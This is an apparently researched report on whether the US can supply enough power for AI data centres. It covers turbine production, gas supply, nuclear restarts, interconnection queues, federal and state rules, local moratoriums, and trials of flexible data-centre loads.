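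### Will manufacturers build enough turbines?

S&P Global estimates that manufacturers' plans could raise the industry's annual production capacity by roughly 30% by 2030. GE Vernova plans to increase its own capacity by 50% from today's level. Strazik expects to have installed about 80% of the new machinery for the expansion by the end of 2027, and the machines typically take another 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output. Cavada says the bottleneck is the capacity of the whole supply chain, including the few foundries that can cast turbine blades.

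Manufacturers have reason to be cautious. US developers added nearly 60 GW of power plants in 2002, almost all gas-fired, and then orders collapsed. In October, Strazik told investors that turbine orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). GE Vernova's contracted capacity rose by 16 GW in the second quarter but by only 6 GW in the third.

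That slowdown looks brief, since GE Vernova now expects to sign 15 to 20 GW of contracts in the fourth quarter, up from its earlier forecast of 13 GW. However, relying on large orders from a few customers carries some risk. One contract, to supply a SoftBank site in Ohio, is for just under 8 GW, or about five months of GE Vernova's output. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November after revising its supply plans for data centre projects, including this one. Strazik says the project is going ahead and that GE Vernova has already collected more than half the contract's value.

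### The 16.4 GW a year that US demand requires

Wood Mackenzie calculated in 2026 that the United States must add 16.4 GW of gas-fired capacity a year through 2035 to meet projected demand. That is about four times the rate between 2023 and 2025, when developers added about 4 GW a year, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*.

GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together deliver about 35 GW of turbines a year. US buyers would need a little under half of that, so turbine output alone would not prevent them from building the new gas plants. Timing is the harder problem, because a developer who orders a turbine today will probably receive it in 2030 or later. Gas plants that open before then will mostly use turbines already on order.

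Developers have proposed far more gas plants than they can build soon. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, an analysis for the research group Global Energy Monitor, Martos (2026) counts 378 GW in development, half of it meant to power data centres directly. At 16.4 GW a year, building all of it would take 23 years. The total includes projects that developers have only announced, many of which will never get a turbine.

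Low electricity prices may also hold back construction. Wood Mackenzie estimates that new gas plants in Texas need $78 to $100 per megawatt-hour to be worth building, while market prices are $30 to $40. An AI company could cover the difference with a long-term contract, which would add little to the cost of its computing. A developer who relies on the open market has no such guarantee. Wood Mackenzie's Chris Seiple warns that if market prices rose enough to attract new plants, everyone's bills would rise, "prompting a political outcry".

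New plants also need skilled workers. CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, found in July 2026 that labour shortages were continuing across the sector, according to the National Law Review. Power plants, transmission lines, factories and data centres all compete for electricians, whose apprenticeships in the United States usually take four or five years. If contractors started training enough people this year, most would qualify in 2030 or 2031, about when the new turbine factories reach full output. Companies can get workers for a project sooner by hiring from other industries and paying people to move, but this might delay other projects.

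### Gas supply and exports

A gas plant that turns 50% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 0.16 billion cubic feet of gas a day for each gigawatt it generates. One hundred gigawatts would need about 16 billion cubic feet a day, or about 15% of the roughly 107 billion the United States produces. Turbines without a steam cycle would burn considerably more.

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) exports already take about as much gas, roughly 15 billion cubic feet a day in 2025, and terminals under construction could double that by about 2030. If exports and gas power for AI each grew by 15 to 16 billion cubic feet a day over five years, US production would have to rise by about 6 billion cubic feet a day each year. It rose by an average of about 4 billion a year from 2017 to 2024, when shale gas was growing rapidly. If gas plants were added at Wood Mackenzie's rate of 16.4 GW a year, exports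 and gas power together would require production to grow by 5 to 6 billion a year.

Drillers could probably manage that at a higher price. For a plant with 50% efficiency, each extra dollar per million British thermal units (the usual unit for gas prices, about 1,000 cubic feet of gas) adds $6.80 per megawatt-hour. That would raise the cost of running an H100 by about one cent an hour. AI companies can easily afford this, so other customers would feel a gas shortage first. In August, S&P Global's analysts said they expect the surge in turbine orders to raise gas and power prices, especially where demand grows faster than supply.

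### The Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in late February 2026, made gas-importing countries more worried about their supply. About a fifth of the world's LNG normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, next to Iran. Buyers who lose Gulf gas look for American gas instead, but US export terminals can liquefy only a limited amount. This limit partly protects US gas prices from a shortage abroad, though each new terminal weakens that protection. Data centres in Europe or Asia that depend on imported LNG are much more exposed to such a shortage.

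The war also increased competition for turbines. Saudi Arabia already orders more of them than any country except the United States. Cavada says the conflict seems to have sped up business in the Gulf, where governments moved quickly to reassure investors and signed contracts for new plants to be delivered after 2030. Bruch told analysts that other buyers had postponed decisions while so much capacity went to US data centres, and that orders from Asia and the Middle East were now coming in. American developers will have to compete with these buyers for the remaining slots.

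High LNG prices could reduce demand for turbines in importing countries by making gas plants more expensive to run. S&P Global considers import costs a substantial risk for new gas plants that run around the clock. But manufacturers report no such effect so far. Siemens Energy told S&P Global that the market was "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained".

### How fast the United States and China build

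Solar farms and batteries avoid the wait for gas turbines, and they make up most of the power capacity the United States is now building. S&P Global (2026) projects that the country will add over 90 GW of capacity in 2026, including 51.2 GW of solar, 25.7 GW of storage and 13.1 GW of wind. After retirements, gas capacity will grow by only 1.7 GW.

Batteries store energy but don't produce it, and solar and wind farms generate well below their capacity on average. At capacity factors of 25% for solar and 35% for wind, the solar and wind capacity added in 2026 would generate an average of about 17 GW, or 150 TWh a year. According to Smith and colleagues' figures, US data centres' electricity use will grow by about 76 TWh a year between 2024 and 2030. One year's new solar and wind farms would generate about twice as much electricity as data centres add in annual demand, but much of it would come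 at the wrong hours or in the wrong places. Some will also replace coal power or serve other customers. This pace of construction may not last, because many developers are hurrying to qualify for expiring tax credits.

China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Its National Energy Administration reported 3,890 GW at the end of the year, up 16%, which implies additions of about 540 GW, including some 315 GW of solar and 120 GW of wind. The US Energy Information Administration counted 53 GW of additions in the United States. China's total includes rooftop solar and the US total includes batteries, but these differences in coverage explain only a small part of the gap.

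China's electricity consumption grew by about 5% in 2025, or roughly 500 TWh, which is over two and a half times what all US data centres used in 2024. A large country can evidently expand its supply much faster than the United States does now. But China kept its factories and construction crews busy through decades of rapid growth, and American companies would need years to reach a similar pace. Gas is an exception, as the United States is building twice as much gas-fired capacity as China, according to a Global Energy Monitor report quoted by EUCI.

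### Nuclear power by date

Restarting a closed reactor is the quickest way to add nuclear power. Owners have set out to restart three in the United States:

| Plant | Capacity | Date planned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | about 800 MW | end of 2025 |
| Crane (formerly Three Mile Island 1), Pennsylvania, for Microsoft | 835 MW | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa, partly for Google | 615 MW | early 2029 |

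Together, the restarted plants would supply a little over 2 GW. The Palisades restart missed its original date. Few other closed plants are in good enough condition to restart, so this option will add little more.

New reactors will take much longer. The last two large reactors built in the United States, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, have a combined capacity of 2.2 GW. Workers poured the first concrete in 2013, and the reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. In 2025 the US government set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. A reactor begun in 2030 would open around 2040 at Vogtle's pace, or between 2035 and 2037 if it took the five to seven years that Chinese builders often need.

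Smaller reactors may open before large ones. TerraPower aims to finish a 345 MW plant in Wyoming around 2030, but it is the first of its design and could easily be late. It would supply about a third of the power that a one-gigawatt data centre needs. New reactors could matter a great deal to AI's power supply in the late 2030s, but they will contribute very little before 2030.

### Data centres in orbit

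Some companies propose to avoid the power grid by putting AI chips on satellites. Google, which announced a research programme called Project Suncatcher in November 2025, says that a solar panel in a suitable orbit is almost always in sunlight and can produce up to eight times as much energy as on the ground. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

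The economics of solar-powered satellites depend on the price of a launch. Google's researchers calculated that at $200 a kilogram, launching them would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt of power. Data centres on the ground spend $570 to $3,000 a year on each kilowatt. At $3,600 a kilogram, which the researchers give as the price on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, launching the satellites would cost about $14,700 a year per kilowatt. They think the price could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s if SpaceX keeps cutting costs as quickly as it has in the past.

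The calculation assumes that satellites last five years and weigh about 20 kilograms per kilowatt, like SpaceX's communications satellites. Satellites supplying one gigawatt would weigh around 20,000 tonnes and need 200 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. At $3,600 a kilogram, the launches would cost about $74 billion, twice EPRI's figure for a whole data centre on the ground. At $200 a kilogram, they would cost about $4 billion.

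Those sums leave out the cost of the satellites and probably much of the weight of the chips and their cooling. In a vacuum, heat can leave only as radiation, so a large data centre would need very large radiators. Failed chips would be hard to repair, and the satellites would have to exchange data as fast as racks in the same building do. Google plans to test two prototype satellites in early 2027. Orbital data centres would need no turbines or large transformers, but if launches become cheap enough only in the mid-2030s, the factories that make this equipment will have had nearly a decade to catch up with demand.

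## Legal and administrative records: permits, grid connections and local opposition

A typical US power plant that opened in 2025 had applied for its grid connection more than five years earlier. In 2005 the wait was under 20 months. Data centres connect through a separate process, which local utilities mostly run and federal regulators are now trying to speed up. Cities and counties have also passed hundreds of moratoriums on data-centre construction, though by October 2026 these had delayed little of the capacity that companies plan to build.

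### How a power plant connects

In much of the country, a regional grid operator decides which new power plants may connect. The largest operator, PJM Interconnection, covers all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate power lines, and its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes PJM's process for connecting new plants.

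1. The developer applies, pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land. The project then joins a list called the interconnection queue.
2. PJM simulates how a group of proposed plants would change the flow of power across the grid. It does this in three phases, and developers can withdraw after each one.
3. PJM works out which upgrades would prevent overloads. Plants that contribute to an overload share the full cost of fixing it, unless the grid needed the upgrade anyway.
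4. The developer signs an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets its costs and operating terms.
5. The utility builds the upgrades, the developer builds the plant, and the plant starts supplying power.

The wait from the first step to the last has roughly tripled in two decades. The table's 2005 figure comes from Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), and its 2008 to 2024 figures come from *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The 2025 figure is also the laboratory's, as reported by the American Public Power Association, and the latest comes from Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

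| Year the plant opened | Median wait since applying |
|---|---|
| 2005 | under 20 months |
| 2008 | 22 months |
| 2015 | 36 months |
| 2024 | 55 months |
| 2025 | over 60 months |
| First half of 2026 | 58 months |

The 2024 figure probably understates the national wait, because 55% of the plants in that sample were in Texas, where connections are faster. All of these figures also reflect past backlogs and rules, since a plant that opened in 2025 applied in about 2020. In 2023 FERC told grid operators to study projects in groups and demand larger deposits. The capacity waiting to connect has since fallen from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW to 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, which is still more than the capacity of all the power plants now operating in the country.

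Most projects in the queue will never open. By the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 77% of the capacity they proposed between 2000 and 2019, and 13% was operating. By number of requests, they had withdrawn 72%. Some developers apply for several sites and keep the cheapest, while others lose their financing or fail to get a permit. Even among projects that signed a grid connection agreement between 2000 and 2021, 36% later withdrew.

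Gas projects have done somewhat better, with 17% of their capacity reaching operation. Developers had 305 GW of gas plants in the queues in mid-2026. If 17% of that opened, it would supply 52 GW, enough to cover about three years of the country's needs, which Wood Mackenzie puts at 16.4 GW a year.

Withdrawals slow down the projects that stay. If a plant that was going to pay for a new line drops out, the grid operator has to study the others again and divide the cost differently. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm that was already operating when its upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after a restudy.

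### How a data centre connects

A data centre usually applies for a grid connection to the local utility, not the regional operator. In PJM's territory, the utility uses its own procedures to study whether its lines and substations can carry the new load. It adds the data centre to its demand forecast and plans any local upgrades. PJM then checks that these upgrades would not harm the wider grid. The developer signs a supply contract, the utility builds the substation and lines, and the data centre raises its power use in stages as its servers arrive.

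There is no national record of these waits comparable to Rand and colleagues' data on power plants. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, quotes Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules their developers want. Companies that use the grid operators' transmission service have told FERC of significant delays in PJM.

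A new power plant pays directly for the grid upgrades it causes, but when a utility upgrades its local grid for a data centre, the cost normally goes into the transmission rates of everyone in that utility's zone, including the data centre. If data centre growth requires a major regional line, PJM divides half the cost among all its zones according to their peak demand and the other half according to how much each zone uses the line.

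Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in one Virginia-based zone, mostly from data centres, led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Arshad describes a Cornell University study of four US grids, which found that data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. Buckeye has an interest in the outcome because its members share these costs, but the Cornell estimate also suggests that other customers pay a large part.

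### Why a grid with spare energy can refuse a customer

Suppose a power line can safely carry 500 MW. It carries 300 MW on average but 480 MW on the hottest afternoon of the year. A new data centre that draws a steady 100 MW would fit easily most of the time, but on that afternoon it would raise the load to 580 MW. The utility has to plan for that afternoon and leave room in case a neighbouring line fails, so it will refuse the connection or make the data centre wait for an upgrade, even though the grid could supply nearly all the energy the data centre needs.

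In 2024, 42% of the generating capacity on the main Texas grid went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress, but the grid still needs most of it on peak days. The grid operator PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet its projected demand, and Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that PJM expects a shortfall from 2027. Some utilities offer to connect data centres sooner if they agree to use less power when demand peaks.

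Large data centres can also disturb the grid by changing their demand suddenly. In July 2024, a line fault in Northern Virginia made data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switch to backup power almost at once, leaving the grid with a large surplus. PJM is now seeking rules to keep data centres connected during brief faults, citing another incident in July 2026. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, limits large users to a change of 20 MW per minute. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

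### The federal rules for large users

In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to standardise how large users connect to interstate transmission lines. According to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, the proposal covered users above 20 MW and suggested finishing connection studies within 60 days for those willing to reduce their demand when asked.

On 18 June 2026, FERC issued separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of writing a national rule. It told each operator to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they did not clearly set out how to study large users on time, meaning within 60 to 90 days. It suggested defining a large user as one of at least 50 MW at a single site. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains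 that separate orders carry less risk of lawsuits than a national rule would.

Federal law also limits what FERC can do. FERC controls interstate transmission, including the studies that determine which upgrades a new user needs. States control retail electricity sales and decide where companies may build data centres. Most of Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's authority.

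In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut off new large users first in an emergency unless they had brought matching new generation. It did so because the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). PJM may keep a registry of large users, but state regulators will have to decide who loses power first.

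All six operators have now answered the June orders. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares their proposals.

| Grid operator | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| PJM | Study plants and large users together in one 12-month process; let users connect sooner if they can cut demand within five minutes |
| SPP | Limit how much other customers pay towards a large user's upgrades |
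| MISO (Midwest and parts of the South) | Standard contracts to recover upgrade costs, and a public dashboard |
| New York | Separate levels of guaranteed and interruptible service |
| California | Local utilities stay in charge; temporary flexible connections |
| New England | Users who want guaranteed service must bring new power supply |

SPP's limit is $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. A one-gigawatt site would therefore have to pay any costs above $25 million itself. New England's condition resembles the one that FERC rejected in PJM, so it may be among the harder to get approved.

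FERC has not yet ruled on these proposals. PJM wants some of its changes to take effect in March 2027, but The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that the joint study will not accept its first applications until late November 2027. Results would arrive in late 2028, three years after Wright's request, and the utilities would still have to build any upgrades.

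### Permits for power lines and sites

An interstate gas pipeline can get its main approval from FERC, but an interstate power line generally needs approval from every state it crosses. A state may see little benefit in a line that serves customers elsewhere. Developers proposed SunZia, an 885-kilometre line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began building it in 2023.

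Federal environmental review adds time when a project needs a federal permit, federal money or federal land. The agency must consider the likely effects and alternatives before it decides. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for the most detailed reviews, though agencies can extend it. A data centre on private land often needs no such review, but it may need federal permits if it affects wetlands, and state and local rules still apply.

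President Trump has issued several orders to speed up construction. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers AI data centres that need more than 100 MW, along with the power plants and equipment that serve them. It directs agencies to simplify their environmental reviews and makes federal land available, including military sites. The American Public Power Association notes that it also directs the Army to consider a standard nationwide permit for building near water. These changes help projects that need federal approval, but they don't override state regulators or local zoning. Using federal land can also add a federal review that a private site would avoid.

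Another order, from April 2025, directs the Energy Department to identify power plants that a region needs and keep large ones from leaving the grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens the Reliability and Security* (2025). This can preserve capacity within months, much sooner than a new plant could add it, but the number of old plants is limited. Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026) reports that Trump also invoked the Defense Production Act for energy infrastructure in April 2026. That law lets the government finance production, which could ease equipment shortages but would not shorten a grid study.

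### Air permits for on-site turbines

Companies can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, but gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. The Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme requires a large new source of pollution to have a permit before construction begins. The permit sets emission limits and normally requires the best available pollution controls.

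The schedule therefore depends partly on what counts as beginning construction. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance that lets developers build foundations, steel frames and outer walls while they wait for the permit. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* estimates that this could save months. Developers still may not install the turbines, the turbine foundations or the pipes that serve the turbines. In May 2026 EPA (2026) proposed adding a similar distinction to its regulations, which would give developers more certainty than guidance does.

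Large power plants also need an operating permit, and EPA has encouraged its regional offices to review these permits faster. However, Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* points out that the law gives opponents 60 days to petition against a permit, starting when EPA's full 45-day review period ends, even if the agency finishes early.

### State laws and pauses

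States have mostly tried to protect other customers without stopping data centres. In June 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which requires new users of at least 75 MW to pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and disclose duplicate requests, and allows ERCOT to have their supply cut in an emergency. Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey have passed laws to protect ratepayers, while Arizona, Illinois and Ohio have frozen tax incentives, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. California passed seven laws in September 2026, mainly on disclosure, environmental studies and grid protection.

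A few states have gone further. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide data-centre moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a $550 million project in the town of Jay. On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres of 50 MW or more, while officials study the centres' effects. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes that the legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 MW. Nearly 12 GW of data centres were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May.

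Pennsylvania kept accepting projects, but an order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed in August requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and to get local approval before the state issues permits, according to McGuireWoods (2026). In Congress, a ratepayer protection bill has passed a committee, and members of both chambers have proposed national moratoriums. These bills will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes them.

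### Local moratoriums and the November elections

By May 2026, state legislators had proposed at least 18 bills for moratoriums on data centres, and local governments had proposed at least 86 moratoriums. By the autumn, SemiAnalysis was tracking more than 300 local moratoriums. Most are temporary freezes on new applications, but some places have banned data centres permanently. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a ban.

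Opponents object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise, pollution from backup generators and the loss of farmland. Some also fear that AI will take their jobs. The opposition includes conservative and left-wing groups. In a University of Pennsylvania survey last summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area.

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose tighter limits in 40 of them. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's count for the whole year as 46 of 47 measures. Measures often reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these places are not a random sample. But the results are so one-sided that local politicians elsewhere will probably notice. Six days after the vote, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027.

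Many of the new limits would block large AI data centres but allow smaller ones. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) finds that the most common kind caps power demand, typically at 25 MW. A one-gigawatt site would draw 40 times that much. State law often protects projects that already have approvals, so the measures will mainly affect sites not yet proposed.

Before the elections, SemiAnalysis checked the moratoriums against its records of individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) summarises the results. About 21 GW of planned capacity was in places with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, were likely to be late. New York's pause accounted for 0.8 GW of that. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of US data-centre capacity to come online in 2027, so the three projects equal about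 6% of that total.

Moratoriums usually left planned data centres unaffected because the projects already had permits, stood outside the area covered, or would not need approval until after the moratorium expired. Michigan's 45 moratoriums affected almost none of the planned capacity. The count excludes Governor Greg Abbott's pause on state environmental permits in Texas, which the law firm Bracewell expected to last until mid-December. It also can't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, reports that governments increasingly impose restrictions before any developer arrives. The effect could therefore be larger for data centres due to open in 2028 or later, although many developers will choose another town.

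### Ireland and China

Ireland faced the conflict between data centres and the grid earlier. In 2021 its energy regulator told the grid operator to consider local grid constraints before offering a data centre a connection, and the operator indicated that Dublin was unlikely to get new data centre connections before 2028. By 2024 data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centres connect if they provide generation or storage that matches their demand, a condition much like the one New England now proposes.

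China's central government plans data centres and power lines together. Its 2022 programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", steers data centres towards eight hubs, several of them in western regions with plentiful wind and sun. The state-owned grid company began building a 3,300-kilometre, 12 GW line from Xinjiang to eastern China in 2016 and was operating it by 2019. The SunZia line is about a quarter as long and carries a quarter as much power, but its developers took 17 years to start construction.

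Residents in China have far fewer ways to object to a new power line. Planners there can also misjudge demand, and some of the new data centres in western China have stood largely idle because customers did not want computing so far away. China builds quickly partly because of better planning and partly because of its different political system, so the United States could copy only part of its approach.

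### How much faster better rules could make it

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for AI and that grid connection rules are the obstacle. It proposes that grid operators auction places in a fast-track queue, so that the most valuable projects go first, and let plants connect before all the upgrades are finished. Experience in Texas gives some support for this. ERCOT connects plants without waiting for wider grid upgrades and reduces their output when lines are full. Since 2010, its projects have taken about 23 months on average to get an agreement, compared with around 35 months for a similar type of connection elsewhere.

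Faster studies would remove only part of the delay. The median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years to get it, so a one-year study would save about two years. But plants that opened in 2024 had typically needed another 35 months after signing, up from 11 months for those opened in 2007. Developers spend that time finding buyers for their power, getting other permits, and waiting for equipment and new lines. Connecting plants faster also has not removed the queue for data centres in Texas. In October 2025 ERCOT had requests to connect 143.5 GW of data centres, although its highest demand ever was about 86 GW.

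Changing the rules also takes years. FERC's 2023 reforms have reduced the backlog of grid connection requests, and the median wait has begun to fall, but it is still close to five years.

Many of the present rules also protect people who gain little from a new data centre. Without a study, a utility might overload its lines, and without contracts that commit the developer to pay, other customers could have to pay for a substation that nobody uses. But protecting them need not slow AI much, because AI companies could pay for all the transmission they need with little change to the cost of their computing. Buckeye's figures work out at $1.2 billion of transmission for each gigawatt of growth, about 3% of the $37 billion that EPRI's ratio implies for a gigawatt data centre.

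A shortage of generating capacity is harder to solve by changing the rules. If PJM connected data centres faster than new plants opened, it would have too little power on peak days, and some customers would lose power. FERC has left the states to decide whether those would be the data centres or other customers nearby.

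## Trials and simulations: running AI on flexible and scattered power

In a 2025 simulation that left out the limits of transmission lines, US power grids could supply 76 GW of new data centres without new power plants if the data centres used less electricity for about 85 hours a year. In small trials, AI clusters have cut their power by up to 40% while their most urgent jobs ran almost normally. Companies could also train one model across many sites, each with a few hundred megawatts of spare power. Both methods use existing capacity more fully, so they help only until the spare capacity runs out.

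### Why grids have spare capacity

Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of the grid is idle for the rest of the year. A grid's load factor is its average demand divided by its peak demand. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), found an average load factor of 53% across 22 areas of the US grid, with the lowest load factors in the desert Southwest.

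In July 2026, extreme heat pushed demand on PJM's grid towards a record. PJM obtained emergency federal authority to reduce some data centres' power use, according to *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* (Betz, 2026).

A flexible load is one that can use less grid power when demand peaks. A data centre can do this by slowing or postponing work, moving it to another region, or switching to its own batteries and generators.

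### The Duke simulation

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in each part of the grid. Together they serve 95% of the country's peak demand. The researchers assumed that each authority could serve no more than its highest summer and winter demand in those nine years. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it would exceed the limit:

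**curtailment rate = energy the new load gives up in a year ÷ energy it would use at full power all year**

Suppose a grid's limit is 100 GW and new data centres want 10 GW. When other customers are using 93 GW, the data centres have to cut 3 GW, or 30% of their load. When the others are using 100 GW, the data centres have to stop drawing grid power. For each authority, Norris and colleagues found how much new load would bring the average curtailment rate over the nine years to a chosen level.

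| Curtailment rate | New load | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut of more than half | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

The 76 GW is about what Smith and colleagues expect all US data centres to draw on average in 2030. A curtailment rate of 0.25% is equivalent to 22 hours a year at zero power. The cuts are spread over 85 hours, so they average about a quarter of the new load.

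That average is easy to mistake for a maximum. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) says that cutting power by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW of data centres. But in the 98 GW case, the new load has to fall by more than 25% in 71 of the 177 hours, and to zero when other customers' demand matches its record. If the data centres could never cut more than 25%, they would raise the record peaks by about 74 GW in total, which the grid would have to cover from its reserves or from new plants.

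Data centres can make deeper cuts in their grid demand without stopping the chips by switching to on-site generators, which Norris and colleagues count as a cut. Canary Media reports that in 2016 Microsoft's energy strategy director helped arrange a deal to do this at a Wyoming data centre with gas-fired backup generators. Most data centres have diesel generators, and pollution rules limit how often those can run.

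### What the simulation leaves out

Norris and colleagues call their study a first-order assessment and warn against treating the result as an accurate estimate of the load the grid could accept. They did not model transmission, so they would miss cases where a new data centre could overload a nearby line even though the region had power to spare. They also left out how quickly power plants can change their output. For spring and autumn they used the summer or winter limit, although owners often close plants for maintenance then.

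Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The study leaves out the reserves that grids keep above their highest recorded demand. It also assumes that data centres would always draw full power if it were available, whereas real ones draw less.

The power plants in the simulation already exist, but they would have to burn more fuel. A steady 76 GW uses about 660 TWh a year, or 16% of US electricity. If efficient gas plants supplied all of it, they would need about 12 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 11% of US production. Plants that stand idle most of the year tend to be less efficient, so the real figure would probably be higher.

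ORFEUS, a Princeton University project, simulated the Texas grid of 2030 with 22 GW of added data centres. Average wholesale prices rose 49%, and the project concluded that the grid could not support them without more supply. This is consistent with the Duke study, which found room for only 10 GW in Texas at a curtailment rate of 0.5%.

In the scenarios of a follow-up study from February 2026, flexible data centres reduce investment in new gas plants by 10% to 50%, according to Duke's Nicholas Institute (2026), which published both studies. If data centres leave the grid only during the costliest 1% or 2% of hours, the reduction is up to 15%, or roughly 12 GW, as Latitude Media reports. That implies about 68 GW of new gas plants would still be built.

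### Trials with real chips

Most of the published trials used software from Emerald AI, a start-up whose investors include NVIDIA. The software receives a request from the grid and chooses which jobs to slow or pause. It can lower the power limit of each GPU, suspend a job after saving its progress, or give a job fewer GPUs.

Colangelo and colleagues describe the first trial, in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. The cluster had 256 older NVIDIA A100 chips, which together can draw about 100 kilowatts. On two days, it cut its power use by 25% for three hours when local demand was expected to peak, and took 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up.

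The researchers had sorted the jobs into four tiers, which let average speed fall by at most 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. Every job stayed within its limit in all 33 experiments. In one mix of jobs, 44% of the GPUs ran inference that the software was not allowed to slow. If all the GPUs drew equal power, the other GPUs would have had to cut theirs by 44% to lower the total by 25%. A site that mostly answers users' requests would have much less room to cut.

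Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, report a harder test in London in December 2025. Over five days, the electricity network company National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests to a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 newer NVIDIA chips, some with no warning. The software did not know when jobs would start or finish. It met all of the more than 200 power targets in those requests:

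- In a replay of a 2019 emergency, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds.
- In other tests, it cut 40% in about a minute.
- It also held cuts of 10% to 40% for between two and ten hours, while high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed.

National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that the requests were simulations based on past events, so the trial tested the cluster's response but did not relieve a real shortage.

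Williams and colleagues also tried moving inference between two 60-kilowatt clusters, one in Virginia and one in Illinois. They limited each GPU in Virginia to 375 watts for three hours, and software sent some of the requests to Illinois. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a reply to begin. But the requests came from a testing program, and power use in Illinois rose by only 3.1 kilowatts.

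Most of the researchers in both studies work for Emerald AI, which sells the software, but the utilities set the targets in Phoenix, and National Grid and EPRI chose the requests in London. In a separate trial by other companies, a cluster of NVIDIA B200 servers cut its electricity use by up to 75% when the grid needed it, according to CPower (2026), one of the companies involved. Its announcement does not give the cluster's size or the length of the cuts.

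### From kilowatts to megawatts

A gigawatt site would draw about 7,700 times as much power as the London cluster. Larger tests have begun, but their operators have published few results. SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026) reports that an entire data centre in California adjusted its load during a period of peak demand, but doesn't give the size of the change. The City of Santa Clara has described a pilot of several megawatts at a data centre where NVIDIA runs AI workloads. The next large test is at a site of nearly 100 MW in Manassas, Virginia, which its developers planned to open by the end of 2026.

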